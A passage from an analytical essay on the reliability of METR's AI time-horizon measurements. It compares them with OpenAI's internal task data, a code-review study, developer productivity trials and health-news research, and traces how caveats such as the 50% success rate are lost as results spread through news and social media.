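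Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from, but this could not explain most of the gap. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the index would have to be wrong by about 25 points to produce a 33-fold error, and only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. METR's own results give a similar ratio without the conversion. Judging by earlier models, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is four to eight hours, or 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The objection is stronger against the ratios of 133 and 177, because the 26.7-hour figure behind them is hard to reconcile with METR's own results.

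Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures and redacted much of METR's evidence about its progress. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take a year and a half even at the recent pace of 3.6 months each, so Anthropic would need a very large lead to close it. Its publications don't suggest such a lead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

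The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR removes tasks it finds to be broken, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to make a bad idea work. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the steepness typical of METR's curves (b = 0.6), the horizon at 94% is about a fifth of the horizon at 80%. Leaving out the impossible tasks would then raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about an hour. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length.

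Naam's first row compares matching models at the same success rate, but the hours may not be comparable. METR's human times are those of newcomers, while an estimate for work inside OpenAI may assume a researcher who already knows the code. On their own codebase, METR's engineers were five to 18 times faster than outsiders. If the OpenAI estimate does assume such a researcher, and OpenAI's researchers have the same advantage, a task that takes them 12 minutes would take METR's testers between one and 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. Agents would still be much less useful than the 40-hour figure suggests to someone who reads it as an experienced employee's week. The main reason would be that agents lack an employee's knowledge of the project.

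### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues added two tests of judgment to METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at rating arguments.

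The same summary quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and with Faisal's account, in which no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Both descriptions agree that models are still weak at this task, and METR's ratings suggest that they have improved.

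The ratings don't measure how fast models are improving. A step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into hours or doublings, and METR's own staff set the threshold. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

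METR had seen the same contrast in earlier tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) described agents that could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

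METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment, although they also credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

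### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring can overstate success even on ordinary programming. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models repair real software and a program runs tests on each repair. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 repairs by AI models and decide whether they would accept each one. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

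Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, human reviewers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring, with a standard error of 2.7. Some of the rejected repairs were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the original problem.

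A gap of this size could explain only part of Naam's ratio. On a curve with METR's typical steepness, lowering a success rate from 62% to 38% cuts the horizon to about a third. The study also doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models might do better.

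Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in its review of coding benchmarks that a test written for one repair may reject another that works equally well. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. It found that the tests had rejected a valid repair for only one problem.

METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Scores under human review rose more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scores under human review rose faster than automatic scores.

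### Timing developers with and without AI

METR has also measured whether AI saves developers time on real work. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised METR and many other experts because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

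The first trial tested tools that developers have since replaced. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the following February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

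METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR required them to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record.

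*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this explanation. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks they withheld were probably of this kind, so the second trial is poor evidence that AI saved little time. METR itself calls the trial only very weak evidence of how much the effect had grown.

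Neither trial tests the time horizon directly, because a developer can fix a model's failed attempt or waste an hour on it. But the trials do show that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily save developers time. In early 2025, developers using models that could solve about half of a set of real software problems worked more slowly than they did without AI.

### Level and slope

AI time horizons may be shorter on real work than on benchmarks, may grow more slowly, or both. A 33-fold difference in length alone would delay every forecast date by about 18 months at the recent pace of growth. Slower doubling would cause longer delays for more distant thresholds.

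OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough estimate of both. The estimates in the table come from fitting METR's formula to each month's success rates, with the two groups treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
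| Fitted 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min | 5 months |
| Fitted 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon is about 18 times shorter than GPT-6 Astra's on METR's tasks, but it grew almost as fast as METR's best measured horizon, which doubled about every four months between February and September. At 80% success, growth nearly stopped. This is consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

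The two rows give very different dates. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working month in spring 2029, about two years later than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon would reach a working month in mid-2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but not until 2041 if it doubled every 19 months.

The 80% trend is the less reliable of the two, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes, not 16, so the trend would show much faster progress even though the agents had done slightly worse. Data on shorter tasks would reduce this problem, but a change in what researchers delegate could still distort the trend at either success rate.

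The evidence is therefore much stronger for a gap in level than for a gap in slope. Agents do worse when a maintainer judges their code, when they work from a colleague's request instead of a complete written brief, and when the task calls for judgment. The size of the gap in hours is uncertain, mainly because nobody has timed people on the delegated tasks. OpenAI could settle much of the question about slope by keeping a fixed sample of past requests, measuring how long its researchers take on some of them, and running each new model on the whole sample.

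## How caveats are lost as results spread

Most of the limits described so far appear in METR's own papers, notes and web pages, which few people read. Most people see the chart in a news report, newsletter or screenshot, often within days of a new result, and by then many of the caveats are missing.

### From METR's page to the retelling

In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report on a British radio station's website, explained the result to a general audience. Wes Roth's newsletter, Natural 20, presented it as a turning point. Two small websites also covered it: AI Newspaper Today, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks*, and Aigazine. Neither site is an authority on AI, but their coverage shows how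 the wording changes as a result spreads.

| METR's statement | Retelling | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| The length of task that the best models complete half the time doubles about every seven months | AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months | Coast FM |
| Opus 4.6 has an estimated 50% chance of success on tasks of about 14.5 hours | It "can reliably complete" tasks of nearly 15 hours | AI Newspaper Today |
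| The horizon is not how long a model can work alone | The model "can sustain coherent work over 14 hours" | AI Newspaper Today |
| The 95% interval describes uncertainty in the estimate | It shows "how variable sustained AI work can be" | Aigazine |
| The human testers had no prior context | They were experts "doing the work they do every day" | Natural 20 |
| One researcher built a simple model of AI timelines | It is "METR's own forecasting model" | Natural 20 |

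"Twice as good" implies a scale of goodness that METR doesn't have. On METR's tasks, a doubling of the horizon goes with a rise of only about six percentage points in the overall score. The Sky News report is more careful further down, where it explains the 50% success rate, adds that even 80% would not be enough for full automation in a company, and quotes METR's Joel Becker as "increasingly nervous" about the measurements. But it then overstates the uncertainty by claiming that AI progress "could just as easily be slowing down". The very wide interval is for a single model, whereas the trend is based on many, and Becker told the same reporter that progress was accelerating.

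AI Newspaper Today uses "reliably" in the same sentence as "50%", although a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. It defines the measure correctly a few paragraphs later. The article also gives the best models of early 2025 a time horizon of 15 to 30 minutes, when METR had measured about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This overstates the following year's growth by one to two doublings.

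Sources with more expertise also use loose wording. Epoch AI's data page *METR Time Horizons* (not the LessWrong post of the same title discussed earlier) describes a model's figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", although models sometimes complete tasks far above their horizons. METR's own 2025 announcement referred to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and gave no success rate in its summary. In his Transformer article criticising the human times, Nathan Witkin cites that summary and METR's first posts about the chart as misleading science communication. He has a point about the missing 50% success rate, which writers working from the summary alone could hardly have included.

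Natural 20 corrects a common misreading by explaining that the vertical axis shows human labour, not the AI's running time. But it describes the upper end of the interval, 98 hours, as more than two working weeks and omits the lower end, which Aigazine gives as six hours. It also argues that halving Claude Opus 4.6's 14.5-hour horizon would leave the slope unchanged. That is true if every model's horizon is wrong by the same factor, but the doubt was about the newest model in particular. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes about two and a half months earlier. The doubling time between the two models is 1.7 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 14.5 hours, and more than six months if it is seven hours.

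The timelines model comes from *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it, describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. The note gives its median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. The newsletter Natural 20 presented this as METR's "median estimate based on the data". Because it mentions the estimate soon after the doubling time, a reader would assume that METR's chart leads to 2032, although Kwa's model does not use time horizons. METR credited the model to "a METR researcher" in its progress report, but it had published the note on its own website, which made it easy to mistake Kwa's estimate for METR's. Kwa opens a later post by warning that the conclusion is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree.

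### The corrected figure

METR published the Opus 4.6 result on 20 February. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours. In that day's entry in its public log, METR mentioned a mistake "that affected our measurements" but gave no old or new figures. It gave the size of the effect in a research note on 20 March (METR, 2026).

Three days before that note, the journalist Derek Thompson published *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026), an article about misreadings of the chart. Its introduction reports METR's February announcement of "more than 14 hours" but omits the correction, which was then two weeks old. The sentence describes the announcement accurately, but a reader would take the figure as current.

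*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2 April 2026) gives the corrected figure of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but it also includes a quotation from Becker that uses "14 and a half hours". Aigazine and AI Newspaper Today give the original figure. PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations*, a summary written by an AI model, is one of the few items about the correction itself.

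These few pages suggest that the correction reached fewer readers than the first number, though they are not a survey of the press. The harm was small, because the difference between 14.5 and 12 hours is a little over a quarter of a doubling, or about one month of progress at four months per doubling. Leaving out the interval misleads readers much more, since the upper end of even the corrected interval is about 13 times the lower end.

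### Claude Mythos in May 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In the same update, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite, so the result was only a lower bound.

Posts on Twitter soon turned to alarm, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote a couple of days later in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. One user joked that horizons would keep doubling until they reached 580 times the age of the universe. Getting there from 16 hours would take about 50 more doublings, whereas the record since GPT-2 covers about 15.

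The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, meaning that the graph could no longer measure the limits of what AI can do. METR's own notice was similar, but it concerned one set of software tasks, not AI capability in general. The word "broken" can also confuse readers. In February Natural 20 had written of Opus 4.6 that "the curve broke", meaning that the model had leapt ahead, not that the measurement had failed.

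Marcus's two main objections were that the figure describes 50% success and that it covers only software tasks. Both are correct, but many of the excited posts left them out. Marcus also argued that the speed-up in recent months probably owed much to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check results, and that few exponential processes continue for long.

Marcus called Wildeford's worry a "red herring" because METR's tasks still left plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success. But room for the model to improve doesn't mean METR can measure the improvement. The 80% horizon was still well inside the suite's range, but METR calculates it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so a shortage of hard tasks affects both. The data are thin at 95%, where a second failure among 30 tasks lowers the success rate from 97% to 93%. In METR's January list of misreadings (METR, 2026),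 Kwa had already ruled out measuring a 99% horizon with this suite.

Marcus's article, which discusses the 16-hour figure at length, also omits METR's notice about measurements above 16 hours, the one limitation METR had added for this result. The notice would have helped the case against panic, because it showed that nobody should infer a leap of a precise size from the new point.

Little evidence supports the argument about tools. Models in METR's tests already use tools, and METR found no significant difference when it replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. Tools may still have contributed during training, but Marcus doesn't estimate how much. Marcus also pointed out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure. This is evidence against a sudden leap, though that trend had itself become steeper in 2024.

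Marcus did make a prediction that others could check, that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent had scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores don't refute a prediction about Mythos Preview, which is an earlier model, but they show that AI agents went on to pass 20%.

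Marcus compares people who extrapolate exponentials to someone who expects a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. Energy, chips or the limits of automatic checking may well slow AI down, but the article doesn't estimate when, so its warning is also weak as a forecast. By September, METR's best measured horizon had reached about 40 hours, on a newer task suite.

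### Why the caveats drop out

The confidence interval is easy to lose because readers have to look for it. Lee explains that visitors to METR's page see the interval for Opus 4.6 by holding the cursor over its dot. A screenshot of the chart doesn't keep this feature, and Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting such screenshots "to death". Cropping the image can also remove the notice about 16 hours.

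The measure also gives each model a single number, which suits headlines and rankings. Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the 14.5-hour result to something like eight or 20 hours. A headline giving the range "eight to 20 hours" would make the record less impressive and the comparison with the previous model harder to state.

Caveats also get lost because attention peaks around a model's release, and careful analysis takes longer. METR's log lists o3 and o4-mini under 16 April 2025, which Marcus's earlier article *The latest AI scaling graph* gives as the day OpenAI released them. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 two weeks after the model came out and corrected it 11 days later. After another 17 days, it published a full account of how the result depends on the method, but by then people had moved on to other models.

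METR prints example tasks beside the time axis, which helps readers picture the difference between four minutes and four hours but also encourages them to treat one task as representative of every task of that length. Thompson's example of a 30-second task is answering a multiple-choice test, and Nguyen and Fithian's example of a four-minute task is "Google this fact". A model can succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another of the same length, as GPT-5 did, so a single example is a poor guide to other tasks of that length. Yet a reader who sees a dot beside a label will naturally assume that the model can do that task.

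Many people who share the chart have a stake in what it seems to prove. Newsletter writers gain readers from a dramatic result, and investors and AI companies benefit when people believe in rapid growth. Critics have stakes too. Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, presents the role of tools as "yet another vindication" of that approach. METR's staff are not detached either. Becker told Sky News about having stopped paying into a pension, and another METR researcher wrote to college friends that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". These personal expectations may be sincere and well informed, but readers can easily mistake them for findings.

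Automated summaries add mistakes of a different kind. The AI-written preview attached to a copy of the MIT Technology Review article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) wrongly describes METR as a research group at MIT, but it keeps the warning that Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from two to 20 hours. AInauten's summary of the article, published under the same title, wrongly calls the chart a bar chart of hacking and self-replication tasks. PulseAugur's automated summary correctly explains that the horizon measures human labour and that the intervals are wide, so the use of AI does not by itself explain the errors.

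### Evidence from health news

Researchers have measured this kind of distortion in health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying results from animals to people.

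| Exaggeration | In news, if the press release had it | In news, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% |

Between a third and two fifths of the press releases contained each kind of exaggeration, which means that much of the distortion began before a journalist was involved. The study could not prove that the press releases caused the errors in the news, because a journalist and a press officer might independently make the same tempting mistake.

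Adams and colleagues tested this more directly in a later trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). They worked with nine British press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to different treatments. For some releases they suggested headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence, and for others an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause.

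When press releases were randomly assigned to receive suggestions for more careful wording, 56% of the resulting news headlines matched the evidence, against 52% for the other releases. The difference was small partly because press officers didn't always follow the suggestions, and some wrote carefully without them. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release was actually worded carefully and 32% when it wasn't, though this comparison was not randomized. Careful wording did not reduce the amount of news coverage.

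News stories repeated explicit caveats much less often. Even when a press release contained one, only about a fifth of the stories repeated it. This suggests that putting the success rate in METR's headline claim would help more than adding another warning further down. The size of the effect may differ for METR, whose results spread mainly through social media rather than university press offices.

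In a small example from November 2026, headlines about METR's announcement reported the finding on judgment but not the 50% success rate. Kinniment and colleagues put a limitation in their title, which states that capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure", and their tests of judgment gave reporters a second finding to use. Faisal's headline said that AI could finish a week's worth of human work but still failed "the Judgment Test". Newsroom America's headline also mentioned verifiable tasks and judgment, but its article never mentions the 50% figure.

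### METR's attempts to correct readings

METR has done far more than most benchmark designers to explain its result. Its web page corrects common misreadings, starting with the idea that the horizon is how long an AI can work alone. David Rein explained the measure at length on the AXRP podcast, and Kwa's January list covers precision, reliability and the differences between fields. After the Opus 4.6 result, Rein wrote on Twitter that when METR called the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

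Huckins's article in MIT Technology Review appeared on 5 February, between the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 results. According to Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR's staff also told the magazine that the caveats would be stripped out whatever they did, and that the trend would probably hold. In its progress report, METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced".

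Both expectations came true. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 15 days later, and the retellings in the first table followed. Since then the best measured horizon has risen from about five hours to about 40, roughly three doublings, though the two figures come from different task suites. Natural 20 did mention the article, but reported that MIT Technology Review had called the chart "misleading". The headline used the word "misunderstood", which faults readers rather than the chart.

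The magazine returned to the subject on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the new article focused on whether progress on automatically checked tasks carries over to work where success is harder to define. It set METR's results beside OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on employees' real tasks, and included the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. This gave readers stronger evidence than another list of misconceptions would have, because it compared the chart with data from elsewhere.

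Newsroom America's version also shows how detail is lost over several steps. It drew on two short summaries of the magazine's article, not on METR's report. Like Faisal, it says the original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, but METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months. Here the error makes progress look less dramatic, because a reader who compares four months then with 3.6 months now would conclude that the pace has hardly changed.

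### Political and investment uses

People now use the chart as evidence well outside AI research, and Nguyen and Fithian list several examples in their introduction. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". The AI safety researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, and suggested that it could likewise guide global strategy on AI risk.

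The time-horizon chart resembles Moore's law and the Keeling Curve more in the shape of its trend than in how it is measured. Transistors and carbon dioxide are physical quantities that anyone with the right equipment can measure again. A time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took on them and which curve it fitted. The Keeling Curve has also kept the same unit for decades, while METR has changed its task suite twice in less than two years. The comparisons are still valid, but they suggest that the chart is more precise than it is.

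Nguyen and Fithian also credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, before the idea became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. They name the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders among those who called for a slowdown. They don't try to separate the chart's influence from that of other evidence.

A call for a slowdown can rest on the long-run doubling time, which most criticisms of the data don't undermine, and on the judgment that rules take years to make. It doesn't need any model's exact horizon. The argument is weaker if it depends on a particular date for the automation of all work, because the chart covers mainly software tasks and doesn't show what horizon would correspond to full automation. The same limits apply to opponents of a slowdown who use doubts about a single model's horizon to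 argue that there is plenty of time.

The Sky News report on Coast FM warned that small changes in AI assessments were moving markets, and that minor adjustments to METR's tests might have meaningfully altered the result. Marcus describes a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, which circulated at about the same time as the Mythos result and was also made by extending recent growth. Revenue is at least measured in dollars, but its growth depends on customers and prices as well as model capabilities.

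Natural 20 went further and treated falling share prices as confirmation of the chart. It cited losses of more than a trillion dollars in software stocks and a 13% fall in IBM's share price, which it attributed to Anthropic's announcement that Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and if the chart has helped form those expectations, a fall in prices can't independently confirm the chart. The Sky News report found little sign of AI in British and American employment figures, and advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising. Becker replied that such figures lag behind events by months.

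### When a caveat becomes a reason for dismissal

Sceptical readers also misread the chart. A comment under Marcus's article on Mythos argued that a logarithmic axis makes linear progress look exponential, and that an ordinary axis would show "steady incremental gains". This is backwards, because an ordinary axis would show a nearly flat line followed by a steep rise. The comment also claimed that METR measures only the 50% level, but METR publishes 80% horizons too.

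Witkin's article makes a more serious case, but its conclusion goes beyond its evidence. Besides the problems with the human times, Witkin points to METR's scores for how "messy" each task is, which are based on 16 factors, such as whether a single mistake has serious consequences or whether the environment changes while the model works. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are closer to real work.

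The low success rate on messier tasks deserved more attention than it got, and it fits later evidence that models do worse on real projects. But it describes the models of early 2025, and a success rate at one time doesn't show how fast the rate is rising. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that models improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. The messiness scores therefore give much more support to the claim that models perform worse in real work than to the claim that we learn "almost nothing" from the trend.

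Witkin concluded that the chart "cannot be saved" and that researchers should look elsewhere. A reader replied under the article that the useful question is how much to change one's views, and that the right amount "is not zero". The reader suggested that critics write down how they expect results to differ under better methods, so that others can test those predictions. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis later tested part of the criticism, and its results support Witkin's doubts about the hours but not the dismissal of the trend.

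Naam's November title, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, has a similar problem. Naam asks forecasters to become "empiricists" now that OpenAI and Google have released data on how their staff use AI. METR's results are also empirical, but they measure performance on different tasks. Naam acknowledges that METR understands this gap and has worked to improve its tests. The company data are good evidence against using the chart to predict how much research AI can do without help, but they don't show that METR's results on its own tasks are wrong.
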